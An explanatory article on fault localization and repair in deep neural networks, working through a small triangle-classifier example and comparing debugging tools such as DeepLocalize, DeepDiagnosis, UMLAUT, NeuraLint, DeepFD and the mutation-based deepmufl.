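# Fault localization and repair in deep neural networks

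## What counts as a fault in a trained network

Fault localization and repair in deep neural networks applies methods, mostly from software debugging, to networks that give wrong outputs after training. Fault localization ranks the parts of a system by how likely each is to be responsible for the system's failures. Repair changes the system so that a failure goes away. The parts are lines of code in an ordinary program, but for a neural network they can be lines of the training program, training examples, or the layers, neurons and individual weights of the trained network.

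A failure is an observed wrong output, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a cat, or a violated requirement. A fault is the part of the program, data or weights that people infer to be the cause. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016), a survey of debugging methods for ordinary programs, uses definitions from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The standard defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure as the system's inability to do what its requirements demand. People dispute whether a trained network contains anything that should be called a fault.

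### A network small enough to follow by hand

Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method on a network that takes three edge lengths and decides whether they form a triangle. They do if each edge is shorter than the other two combined. The network has two layers of two neurons each. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. This network uses ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The two neurons of the last layer stand for "triangle" and "not a triangle", and the larger output decides, with ties going to "not a triangle". The network has ten weights and four biases in total.

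After training, one neuron in the first layer had input weights of about 1.02, −0.76 and −1.04. Ignoring its bias, the edges 10, 2 and 3, which form no triangle, give 10.2 − 1.52 − 3.12 = 5.56. The edges 3, 4 and 5, which do form a triangle, give −5.18, which ReLU sets to 0. So the neuron roughly detects a first edge that is too long. It learned this rule in training, without anyone writing it down.

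Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them using a loss function, which expresses the gap between the network's output and the right answer as one number. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

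The arithmetic for one weight is short. Suppose, with made-up values for the second layer, that the "not a triangle" output is 0.1 times the activation of the long-edge neuron, and that the "triangle" output always sits at 0.7. For the edges 10, 2 and 3 the outputs are 0.556 and 0.7, so the network answers "triangle" and fails. Let the desired value of the "not a triangle" output *o* be 1 and the loss *L* be the squared difference, (0.556 − 1)² = 0.197. For the weight *w* = 0.1, the chain rule of calculus gives

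∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*o* × ∂*o*/∂*w* = 2(0.556 − 1) × 5.56 ≈ −4.94.

The minus sign means that increasing the weight reduces the loss. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01, the weight rises to 0.149, the output rises to 0.83, and the loss falls to about 0.03. Since 0.83 exceeds 0.7, the network now gets this input right.

### How programmers find a fault

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) describes the established routine for locating faults in ordinary software, then adapts it to neurons. In the software routine, a developer runs a set of tests and splits them into passing and failing. A tool records which program elements each test executed and uses those records to give every element a suspiciousness score. The developer then inspects the elements, starting with the most suspicious, until they find the faulty one and fix it.

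Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2025) retell a classic example in *How Execution Features Relate to Failures*. A function called middle() should return the middle one of three numbers x, y and z, but its line 6 returns y instead of x, so middle(2, 1, 3) gives 1 instead of 2. Only the failing test in the original set of four executes line 6, so it is correctly identified as the most suspicious line. A fifth test, middle(1, 1, 3), also executes line 6 but passes because x and y are equal. Adding this test weakens the line's correlation with failure, even though the fault is still there.

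Harmless lines can also appear faulty. *ACDC* (2017), a paper on generating software patches automatically, attributes this to confounding, in which a third factor causes both a line's execution and the failure. For example, a harmless line may run only because a faulty line sent the program to it. The review *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) found that statistical corrections for confounding improved localization on average in every evaluation it covered, as measured by the share of statements a developer must read before reaching the fault. It also found that few papers had tried to explain the improvement.

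To confirm the cause of a failure, a developer runs an experiment. Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* works through a sorting program that prints "0 11" when given 11 and 14. Zeller finds that the sorting routine receives a list size of 3 instead of 2. He stops the program in a debugger, sets the size to 2, and resumes it, and the output is correct. He then traces the wrong size to the line that passes it in and corrects that line, which also fixes the output. He calls the line the cause because the failure occurs with the original line and not with the corrected one.

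Both interventions in the story succeeded, but only one changed the faulty code. Zeller (2003) distinguishes a defect, which is a piece of code that can cause an infection, from an infection, which is a corrupted part of the program's state that can cause a failure. Resetting the size by hand removed the infection but not the defect, so the next run would have failed again.

### Three places to look

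Little of this applies unchanged to neural networks. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) point out in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that a deep learning program typically executes all of its lines on every run, so a record of which lines ran cannot separate passing from failing inputs. They also note that a single wrong classification need not indicate a bug, since no statistical model is guaranteed to be 100% accurate. An engineer therefore has to decide which failures need explaining and then where to look for the explanation.

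A fault can lie in the training program and its settings. Morovati and colleagues reproduce a question from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow about a text classifier that ran without crashing but performed badly. The programmer had chosen a loss function meant for yes-or-no decisions, although the network had to pick one class from a list. The triangle network has a similar fault. In Ghanbari and colleagues' account, the programmer gave its last layer ReLU, where a classifier normally uses softmax, a function that turns the outputs into proportions adding up to 1. Replacing ReLU raised the number of correct answers on six invented test cases from two to four. Six invented cases are weak evidence, but the example shows a repair that edits the program and not the weights.

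Faults can also lie in the training data. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They stress that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, for example because of a badly set learning rate or an unrepresentative training set. Interviewees mentioned too little training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, while the written material contained one case of wrong labels and none of too little data. Posting on a forum can't fix a shortage of data, so a collection of faults mined from public code will undercount faults in training data.

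Learned weights are not among the taxonomy's five top-level categories, which are the model's structure, its inputs, its training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. Eniser and colleagues nevertheless look for the fault in the weights. They describe the most suspicious neurons as probably "undertrained", with weights that still need calibration, and add that singling out one defective neuron has limited value because every output depends on many neurons.

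### Can a weight be at fault?

In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) present Arachne, a tool that corrects wrong outputs by searching for new values for a few weights. They use the word "fault" throughout, but only for convenience. They argue that people commit the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and some of it is expected. They explicitly leave the philosophical question open. Because nobody commits these faults, nobody can document them, so there is no catalogue of true causes against which to check a localization tool. Sohn and colleagues had to create failures by cutting training short.

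The strength of the objection depends on how a fault is defined. De Souza and colleagues add to the IEEE definition that a developer must have inserted the fault, which rules out learned weights. Zeller defines a defect as any piece of code that can cause the infection, without mentioning who wrote it. He remarks in a footnote that whom to blame "is a political, not a technical question". A weight could qualify under a causal definition like this if changing it makes the failure go away.

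Too many weights would qualify, because almost any weight with some influence on an output can flip that output if changed enough. Zeller's term "infected state" may fit better. If a wrong loss function or a batch of wrong labels distorted the training, the weights are more like the infected state than the defect, because they carry the damage from its source to the output. Patching them can stop the failure, but retraining with the same program and data can bring it back. Sohn and colleagues appear to accept something like this, since they present their patches as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly. If the program and data were sound, and the network errs on a few inputs in a hundred because it learned from a finite sample, there may be no fault to find, even if changing a particular weight is a convenient way to correct an error.

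### Telling a cause from a correlate

A high suspiciousness score shows that a part of the network correlates with failure. Treating that part as a cause requires more evidence, and the same three tests apply to any part.

The removal test is Zeller's experiment of changing the part and seeing whether the failure disappears. The generalization test checks whether the change also fixes similar failing inputs that were not used to compute it. This matters because anyone can make a failing test pass by adding a line that returns the right answer for that one input. Engineers call the inputs used to compute a repair the repair set and the similar, unused ones the generalization set. The drawdown test measures drawdown, the amount of previously correct behaviour lost because of the change. Zeller asks for this check too, warning that a fix that removes the failure may introduce new problems.

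The triangle network with the made-up second layer shows how the tests can give different results. The repair set contains the edges 10, 2, 3. The edges 9, 2, 3 serve as a related but unseen input, and the genuine triangle 3, 4, 5 tests whether the repair preserves correct behaviour.

| Change to the network | 10, 2, 3 (no triangle) | 9, 2, 3 (no triangle) | 3, 4, 5 (triangle) |
|---|---|---|---|
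| None | wrong | wrong | right |
| Weight from 0.1 to 0.149 | right | wrong | right |
| Weight from 0.1 to 0.2 | right | right | right |
| "Triangle" output from 0.7 to 0 | right | right | wrong |
| "Triangle" output from 0.7 to 0.4 | right | right | right |

The single training step worked out earlier passes the removal test but fails on the neighbouring input, where the "not a triangle" output reaches only 0.68. Setting the "triangle" output to zero repairs both failures, but only because the network then classifies every input as "not a triangle".

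Two changes, in different neurons, pass all three tests. One strengthens the evidence against a triangle, and the other lowers the threshold this evidence has to reach. The table does not show which of the two numbers was faulty, and it is not clear that the question has an answer. The tests can rule out a part that merely varied with the failure and can show that a part is a good place to intervene, but they do not show that it is the only such place or that something went wrong there.

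Real training programs have the same ambiguity. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) took faulty models with a known fix and searched for other changes that worked as well or better. When only the known fix counted, the best existing localization tool had an average recall (the share of listed faults a tool finds) of 0.31. When the alternative fixes also counted, the best average recall was 0.61. Much of the apparent failure in localization came from tools identifying a different repair that also worked.

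### The recurring test beds

Most experiments in the field reuse a few small tasks. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, which a network has to identify. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is harder, and networks trained on it make natural errors that researchers can work on. For example, the most common error made by the classifier of Sohn and colleagues was mistaking cats for dogs.

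The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn to avoid a collision, given the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. Their written safety requirements can each cover a whole region of inputs. For example, the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. A failure can therefore be a violation of one of these requirements as well as a wrong answer to a single input.

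## Checking the training program and its settings first

Some failing networks have a fault that no change to the weights can repair. Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepDiagnosis*, reproduce a Stack Overflow question about a yes-or-no classifier whose last layer produces one number and passes it through softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs. With a single output *z*, that comes to

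*e*ᶻ / *e*ᶻ = 1.

The network outputs "yes" for every input, whatever its weights are. Training cannot fix this, because a constant output has zero gradient with respect to every weight, so the weights don't change. The programmer needed the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns one number into a value between 0 and 1.

With a wrong loss function or learning rate, better weights still exist for the same network. But either mistake usually affects weights throughout the network, so patching a few of them leaves the rest as they were. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) describes the cause of a network's misbehaviour as spread across its structure. When the training program is at fault, the damage is spread out in this way, but the cause can be a single line of code. An engineer who finds that line can correct it and retrain without searching the weights.

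### What training looks like when it goes wrong

Programs with mistakes like these often finish without an error message, and the signs appear only in the numbers that training produces. The table gives the main symptoms, the rule DeepDiagnosis uses to detect each one, and the mistakes that Wardat and colleagues list as likely causes.

NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Sigmoid and tanh are activation functions that map any number into a fixed range. They flatten out at both ends, where they are called "saturated". A batch is the group of examples used for one update of the weights, and the optimizer computes that update from the gradients.

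| Symptom | Detection rule | Possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stuck, or accuracy not rising | no improvement on the mean of the last five steps | unsuitable data, too many or too few layers, learning rate too high or low, wrong activation function |
| NaN or infinite values | any in a layer's outputs or weights | learning rate too high, bad starting weights, unsuitable data |
| Dead neurons | over 70% of a ReLU layer outputs zero | learning rate too high or low, large negative bias, bad starting weights |
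| Saturated neurons | over half of a sigmoid or tanh layer receives inputs beyond ±5 | inputs too large or small, bad starting weights, learning rate too high or low |
| Vanishing gradient | mean size of a layer's gradients below 0.0000001 | too many layers, sigmoid or tanh in the hidden layers, learning rate too low, bad starting weights |
| Exploding gradient | NaN or infinite gradients | learning rate too high, bad starting weights, unsuitable data, very large batches |
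| Weights not changing | same value for five steps | learning rate too low, wrong optimizer, bad starting weights, wrong loss or last activation function |

Vanishing gradients come from the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive layers. The slope of the sigmoid function is never more than 0.25, so with weights of around 1, twelve sigmoid layers can multiply a gradient by 0.25¹², or about 0.00000006. That is below the threshold in the table.

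The learning rate appears in every row and bad starting weights in all but one, so a symptom alone rarely identifies the mistake. The triangle network, whose last layer uses ReLU, shows why. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step raises a weight from 0.1 to 0.149 and corrects the answer for the edges 10, 2 and 3. With a learning rate of 1, the same step raises the weight to about 5.04. The "not a triangle" output jumps to 28, although its target is 1, and the loss rises from 0.197 to about 729. The next gradient is about 300, so the second step lowers the weight to about −295. The output neuron's sum is now negative, where ReLU outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0, so the neuron is dead. The loss on this input stays at 1, and the network classifies every input as a triangle.

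Any negative starting weight would have led to the same end state, even if the learning rate had not been too high. To find out which was the cause, an engineer can change only the learning rate, to 0.01, and rerun the program. The network will now learn if the learning rate was the mistake, whereas a bad starting weight will still leave the neuron dead. The loss history also helps, since the loss shoots up first only when the learning rate is too high.

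### Recording the training run

Several tools automate this kind of check by reading the training program or recording what happens while it runs. In contrast, deepmufl, which Ghanbari and colleagues tried on the triangle network, changes a finished model.

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) takes a program and its training data, and monitors training through a callback in Keras, a library for building neural networks. A callback is a function that Keras runs at fixed points in training. After each batch, this one reads every layer's outputs, weights and gradients, along with the loss and accuracy. It takes the mean of each layer's values and raises an alarm if that mean is NaN or infinite, is zero too often, or has not changed over the last 50 iterations. The tool then reports the layer, the iteration, and the phase of training (computing the outputs or passing the gradients back).

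The DeepLocalize evaluation used 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, taking the correct diagnosis for each from the forum answer or code change that fixed it. The tool detected a fault in 34 programs and found the root cause in 21. Three stopping checks built into Keras together detected faults in 32 but located none of them, so DeepLocalize's advantage is almost entirely in locating faults. All 40 programs were faulty, so the test could not measure false alarms. Some of the wrong locations came from symptoms spreading between layers. In one program, the loss function and optimizer were wrong, but the tool pointed to the weights of an early layer.

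DeepDiagnosis also suggests a fix. It uses a decision tree of 24 rules to choose one of seven suggestions, such as changing the loss function, based on the symptom, the phase and the layer. For dead neurons, it first checks whether the data lie between −1 and 1, then whether the weights vary too little or too much, and then whether each layer's gradients are about a thousandth the size of its weights. If it finds no problem, it suggests changing the activation function. The checks run in order of how common each mistake is, and Wardat and colleagues report that other orders affected only the time taken.

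DeepDiagnosis detected 46 of 53 faulty programs, located the fault in 34, and suggested the right change in 28. DeepLocalize detected 45 of the same programs and located the fault in 26. On a second collection of 203 faulty models, DeepLocalize detected more than DeepDiagnosis, 191 to 138.

The researchers also ran DeepDiagnosis on models with no known fault. It reported dead neurons in 35 of 78 working MNIST classifiers and in 21 of 35 working CIFAR-10 classifiers. DeepLocalize reported a problem in every model in both groups. A network can work even when more than 70% of the neurons in a layer are switched off, so a programmer who sees the dead-neuron warning in a failing network can't assume that the dead neurons explain the failure.

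### Checking rules of good practice

*UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) collects ten checks from textbooks, lecture notes and practitioners' blogs. A programmer attaches UMLAUT to a Keras program with three lines of code. Some checks run before training, such as a search for consecutive layers with no activation function between them, which are mathematically equivalent to a single layer. Others run after each epoch (one pass through the training data), including one that flags a learning rate outside the range from 0.0000001 to 0.01. The output is a web page that explains each problem, gives a code snippet for the suggested fix and, for some problems, links to the suspect line.

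In a study by Schoop and colleagues, fifteen participants found and fixed significantly more bugs with UMLAUT than in a baseline condition. This result is closer to what a programmer cares about than a detection count, but the study used only six bugs, all planted in two programs, and did not measure how often the advice was wrong. Another of UMLAUT's ten checks warns of leaked test data if accuracy on held-out examples passes 95% after the third epoch, which is routine for a good MNIST classifier. In the DeepDiagnosis comparison, UMLAUT also warned of possible overfitting in 68 of the 78 working MNIST models.

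*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuraLint, which checks a program without a training run. It converts the source code into a graph whose nodes stand for the layers, loss function, optimizer and data, then searches the graph for patterns that break any of 23 rules and attaches a fault code where a rule fails. For example, one rule forbids starting all weights at the same value, because the neurons in a layer would then receive identical gradients and never learn different things.

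NeuraLint found 64 faults and design problems in 34 real programs. Its recall was 70.5%, and all of its reports were correct (100% precision). Its rules came partly from published collections of Stack Overflow and GitHub bugs, and the test programs came from the same two sites, so I expect lower figures on programs from elsewhere.

Some of the 23 rules are design conventions, such as making layers progressively narrower, and a network that breaks one may still work well. NeuraLint also can't check whether a learning rate is suitable, because the right value depends on the data.

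### One program, four diagnoses

Before the fix, Wardat and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 and a loss of 7.67 for the softmax classifier. A network that always answers "yes" also has an accuracy of 0.50 when half the right answers are "yes".

The loss fits the same explanation. For each example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. That is −log 1 = 0 for the "yes" examples. For the "no" examples it would be infinite, but Keras caps it at about 15.3, so the average over two equal halves is 7.67. A sigmoid output with an enormous positive bias would produce the same numbers, so we can infer the network's behavior from them but not its cause.

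In the DeepDiagnosis comparison, four tools examined the program:

- DeepLocalize reported a numerical error in the gradients of layer 7 after about 2 seconds. That is the layer just before the softmax.
- DeepDiagnosis reported the same error after 35 seconds and added that the activation function at layer 8, the softmax, should change.
- AutoTrainer, which tries out repairs one after another, detected dead neurons. It spent 496 seconds on other activation functions and extra layers, and none of them worked.
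- UMLAUT reported nothing. One of its rules requires a softmax before this kind of loss function, and the program has one.

NeuraLint's rules cover this mistake, which is visible in the source code before training. With the corrected program, the loss fell to 0.00 and the accuracy rose to 1.00.

The version of the program in *DeepDiagnosis* also wrongly applies ReLU to the number just before the softmax. ReLU never outputs a negative number, and sigmoid turns zero into 0.5, so if only the softmax were replaced with a sigmoid, the network could never give "no" a probability above one half. The ReLU must be removed as well.

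### Learning the diagnosis from faulty runs

Hand-written thresholds produce many of the false alarms, and two tools replace them with classifiers trained on examples of faulty programs. *DeepFD* (2022) learns from working programs and copies of them with up to five deliberate mistakes. Each mistake is a changed loss function, optimizer, learning rate or activation function, or too few epochs. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which independently compared several of these tools, describes the method. DeepFD trains every copy, records much the same numbers as DeepLocalize, and uses statistics such as the variance to condense them into 160 features. Three classifiers learn to predict the mistakes from these features. One finds the most similar runs among the examples and returns their labels.

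Given a new program, DeepFD reports every mistake that at least one of its three classifiers predicts, along with the suspicious lines of code. This makes it less likely to miss a mistake but more likely to report one that isn't there. It can only identify its five types of mistake. Its own evaluation compared it with AutoTrainer and DeepLocalize over ten runs but gave no running times. It was the most effective tool in the independent comparison, with the average recall of 0.61 mentioned earlier.

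*An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (Wardat, Le and colleagues, 2023) presents Deep4Deep, which uses an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, to estimate the probability of each of eight types of mistake. The LSTM's inputs are a description of the structure of the network being checked and 15 kinds of measurement from each epoch. DeepDiagnosis raises an alarm when 70% of neurons are dead, whereas Deep4Deep passes the percentage to the LSTM, which learns from examples how much it matters.

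Wardat and colleagues illustrate the tool on an MNIST program with two problems. The program uses mean squared error as its loss function instead of the usual cross-entropy, and it uses SGD, a basic optimizer, instead of the newer Adam.

| Tool | Diagnosis | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| UMLAUT | none | 700 |
| DeepLocalize | error in layer 7 while computing outputs | 20 |
| DeepDiagnosis | error in layer 7; change the loss function | 38 |
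| AutoTrainer | training does not converge; replaced SGD with Adam | 1,140 |
| Deep4Deep | wrong loss function and wrong optimizer | 2,936 |

Only Deep4Deep identified both, though it is debatable whether SGD is a mistake, since many working programs use it. In the wider evaluation, Deep4Deep beat earlier tools on programs with injected mistakes but was only comparable to them on real ones. Its training examples also came from a tool that injects mistakes into programs, so they probably resemble the injected mistakes in the evaluation. The result on real programs is therefore the better guide to its performance.

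### Whole pipelines, language models and larger networks

A callback inside the training loop cannot detect faults that lie outside the training run, such as a library mismatch that arises only at deployment. Morovati and colleagues built FL4Deep, which gathers facts about the data, the settings and the installed software into a graph and applies rules to it to rank possible faults. On 100 faulty scripts, it was more accurate than four earlier tools on three of six types of fault: problems with the data (84%), different library versions in training and deployment (100%), and the loss function (69%).

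DeepLocalize, DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT all attach to Keras, so they do not work without changes on programs written with PyTorch, another widely used library. PyTorch also leaves more to the programmer, such as clearing old gradients, which otherwise add up from step to step. NeuraLint has a rule that checks for this missing step.

A general-purpose language model can read either kind of program. Kim and colleagues gave faulty programs to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and asked for a list of possible causes. They repeated each request ten times because the answers varied, and matched the answers to types of fault by hand. GPT-4 had the highest average recall of the methods they tested, 0.91, and was the fastest. Recall does not penalise wrong guesses, so a long list of causes can score well. Some of the test programs contained real faults that people had reported publicly, so their solutions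 may have been in GPT-4's training data.

There is much less evidence about large networks. In the DeepLocalize benchmark, 23 of the 30 Stack Overflow programs have fewer than 10,000 weights and biases, and one has four. Kim and colleagues also tested methods that repair the training program, including AutoTrainer, automatic searches over settings, and language models. Only the language models worked consistently on the larger and more complex networks.

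## Finding a faulty layer by mutating the model

Unlike the tools that check the training program, deepmufl, by Ghanbari and colleagues, needs only the finished model and some test inputs with known answers. It makes many copies of the model, each with one small deliberate change, and ranks the layers by how the changes affect the model's answers. The changed copies are called mutants, and both the name and the idea come from ordinary software testing.

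### Mutants in ordinary programs

Programmers first used mutants to judge their tests. A mutation tool makes copies of a program, changes one detail in each (a plus sign to a minus, say), and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original program's. Tests that kill few mutants would probably miss real mistakes too. deepmufl borrows two methods, Metallaxis and MUSE, that instead use mutants to locate faults. Both mutate a program that already fails some tests.

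Papadakis and Le Traon, in *Metallaxis-FL*, treat the unknown fault as a mutant that somebody made by accident. They observe that the same tests tend to kill all the mutants of one statement. So if a mutant dies mostly on the tests that the program already fails, the fault probably lies in the statement that the mutant changed. Let *f*(*m*) be the number of failing tests that kill mutant *m*, *p*(*m*) the number of passing tests that kill it, and *F* the number of failing tests in total. The mutant's suspiciousness score, by a formula known as Ochiai, is

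*f*(*m*) / √(*F* × (*f*(*m*) + *p*(*m*))).

A statement gets the highest score among its mutants. deepmufl also offers a simpler formula, SBI, which is just *f*(*m*) / (*f*(*m*) + *p*(*m*)).

MUSE, which Moon, Kim and colleagues, in *Ask the Mutants*, introduced, looks for repairs. Changing a faulty statement may fix it, whereas changing a correct one can only add a second fault. Here *f*(*m*) counts only the failing tests that the mutant makes pass, *p*(*m*) counts only the passing tests that it makes fail, and *P* is the number of passing tests. A statement's score is the average over its mutants of

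*f*(*m*)/*F* − α × *p*(*m*)/*P*, with α = (*R*/*F*) × (*P*/*B*).

*R* is the total number of times that mutants of the program turned a failing test into a passing one, and *B* is the total number of times the reverse happened. A mutation is more likely to break a program than to fix it, so α scales the breakages down to make the average score across all the program's mutants zero.

Moon and colleagues work through a function that should store the larger of *x* and *y* but begins by storing −*x* instead of *x*. It fails two of five tests. Twelve mutants, two for each statement, give *R* = 3 and *B* = 19, so α = (3/2) × (3/19) ≈ 0.24. One mutant of the faulty statement breaks a passing test, and the other stores *x* and repairs both failures. The faulty statement therefore scores ½ × [(0 − 0.24 × 1/3) + (1 − 0)] = 0.46, and the next highest score is 0.09. Three methods that compare only which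 statements each test executes ranked the faulty statement fifth of six.

MUSE did well there because one of the mutants was the correct program. In *Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016) give an example with no correct mutant, using the middle-of-three function with the same *y*-for-*x* fault. On the failing test (3, 1, 5), the function returns 1 instead of 3. Their mutants only add or subtract 1, so the faulty line returns 2 or 0. Both are still wrong, so no failing test passes, *R* is zero, and MUSE scores every statement zero. Metallaxis, however, only requires a mutant to change the output, and these mutants do. One failing and one passing test kill each mutant of the faulty line, so the line scores 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71, the highest in the function.

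Both methods are weaker on real bugs than the examples suggest. In 30 bugs from widely used C programs, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues had to inspect 18% of the statements with Metallaxis and 37% with MUSE before reaching the fault. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016) compared seven methods on 323 real faults in Java programs. Metallaxis came sixth and MUSE seventh, behind five methods that use only records of which statements ran, although Metallaxis had come first on 3,242 artificial faults.

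### From statements to layers

deepmufl treats a layer the way these methods treat a statement. It takes a saved Keras model and applies 79 mutation rules. Some add 1 to the weights of a neuron, subtract 1, double them or halve them, and others do the same to its bias. There are also rules that replace an activation function, delete or duplicate a layer, or change the size of an image filter by one. Ghanbari and colleagues chose fixed amounts over random ones so that the same model always gets the same ranking.

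The tool runs the original model on the test inputs, splits them into passing and failing, and stores the outputs. Then it runs every mutant on every input and fills in a matrix with one row per mutant and one column per test. Each cell records whether the mutant affected the test, did not affect it, or could not run, which can happen when a changed layer no longer fits the layers next to it.

The user chooses between two definitions of when a mutant affects a test. Under the narrow definition, a right answer must become wrong or a wrong one right. Under the broad definition, any change of output counts, such as the label for a picture of a cat changing from "dog" to "ship". MUSE works only with the narrow definition. For networks that predict a number, deepmufl treats two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.001.

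The tool uses the matrix to compute a suspiciousness score for each layer, then lists the layers from highest to lowest score, each with its mutants. The programmer can also use the mutants to look for a repair. For example, if replacing an activation function had the largest effect, the programmer can try that replacement in the program and retrain.

### Twelve mutants of the triangle network

The triangle network passes two of its six tests and fails the other four. To keep the example small, Ghanbari and colleagues apply three mutation rules to each of its four neurons. The problem has only two possible answers, so a mutant that changes the answer on a failing test makes that answer correct.

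| Layer | Change | Failing tests corrected (of 4) | Passing tests broken (of 2) | SBI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halve the weights of either neuron (2 mutants) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Halve the bias of either neuron (2 mutants) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Replace ReLU with softmax (2 mutants) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Halve the weights of the "triangle" or the "not a triangle" neuron (2 mutants) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
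| 2 | Halve the bias of one output neuron | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Halve the bias of the other output neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Replace ReLU with softmax (2 mutants) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Metallaxis takes the highest score in each layer, which gives layer 2 a score of 1 and layer 1 a score of 0. The fault is indeed in layer 2, which should have used softmax.

The arithmetic also explains why the softmax mutants work. Softmax keeps the two output sums in the same order, whereas ReLU turns both into zero when neither is positive, and the tie rule then gives "not a triangle". Replacing ReLU with softmax can change the network's answer only in those cases, so the three corrected tests must be real triangles on which neither sum was positive.

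MUSE ranks the layers in the same order. The six mutants of layer 2 correct failing tests in 13 of 24 cases and break passing ones in 4 of 12, so the average shares are 0.54 and 0.33. Ghanbari and colleagues compute α separately for each layer and count each test once, however many mutants change it. For layer 2, α is 1 and the score is 0.54 − 0.33 = 0.21. For layer 1, where no mutant corrects a failing test, α and the score are both 0. With α computed over the whole network, as Moon and colleagues defined it, the scores would be 0.36 for layer 2 and −0.36 for layer 1. The version in deepmufl gives a layer whose mutants only break passing tests the same score as one whose mutants change no test results.

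### The 2023 evaluation

Ghanbari and colleagues started from 8,412 Stack Overflow questions about Keras and kept those where they could reproduce the problem and deepmufl supported the type of fault. They added seven programs from the DeepLocalize benchmark, for a total of 109 faulty programs. They counted a fault as found if deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first. The other tools don't rank layers, so for most of them a message that named the right layer or described the cause was enough.

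| Method | Activation function (80) | Model type or properties (4) | Layer properties (17) | Missing, extra or wrong layer (8) | Total (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepmufl, MUSE | 41 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 53 |
| deepmufl, Metallaxis, Ochiai, narrow | 36 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 47 |
| deepmufl, Metallaxis, SBI, narrow | 31 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| deepmufl, Metallaxis, Ochiai, broad | 29 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| deepmufl, Metallaxis, SBI, broad | 18 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
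| DeepDiagnosis | 22 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| DeepLocalize | 21 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| UMLAUT | 18 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| NeuraLint | 15 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 21 |

Most of MUSE's lead comes from faults in activation functions, which make up 80 of the 109 faults. On layer properties, such as the number of neurons or filter size, MUSE only ties with UMLAUT. UMLAUT's count of 18 activation faults may overstate its ability to find them, since Morovati and colleagues later found that it reported an activation fault in every program they tested.

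MUSE found 21 faults that none of the four other tools found. One was in a network that predicts a number and uses ReLU in its last layer, so it cannot output the negative values among its targets. The loss still falls during training and nothing looks abnormal, so DeepLocalize and DeepDiagnosis reported nothing. UMLAUT recommended a softmax layer, and NeuraLint attributed the fault to the loss function. Together the five tools found 87 of the 109 faults.

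Testing all the mutants took 1,040 seconds on average, on top of about 1,150 seconds of training. Using a random half of the mutants cut testing time to 563 seconds, but cut total time, including training, by only about a fifth. With that half, MUSE still found 49 of the 53 faults it had found with the full set, and with a quarter of the mutants it found 42. NeuraLint, which requires no training, needed about 3 seconds per program.

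### How much a high rank proves

deepmufl examines only the finished model, so it can't detect a bad learning rate or unsuitable training data, and Ghanbari and colleagues left programs with such faults out of the 109 used in the comparison. They argue that this is fair because the four other tools also target faults in the model's structure, and they say that deepmufl is not a replacement for those tools. Still, the success rate of 53 out of 109 applies only to the kinds of fault that deepmufl can handle, and a programmer with a failing network doesn't know in advance whether the fault is one of those.

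The evaluation also doesn't compare deepmufl with guessing. A random choice would be right half the time in a two-layer network, and both programs that Ghanbari and colleagues print in full have two layers. Always choosing the last layer might also do well, because many mistakes involve the final activation function. The published results are grouped by type of fault, not by the faulty layer's position, so readers can't tell how much better deepmufl is than always choosing the last layer.

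The 24 networks among the 109 that predict numbers raise another doubt. If a prediction must come within 0.001 of its target to pass, a poor network will probably fail nearly every test. Metallaxis with SBI then has almost no passing tests to compare against, so any layer with a mutant that affects a failing test scores close to 1.

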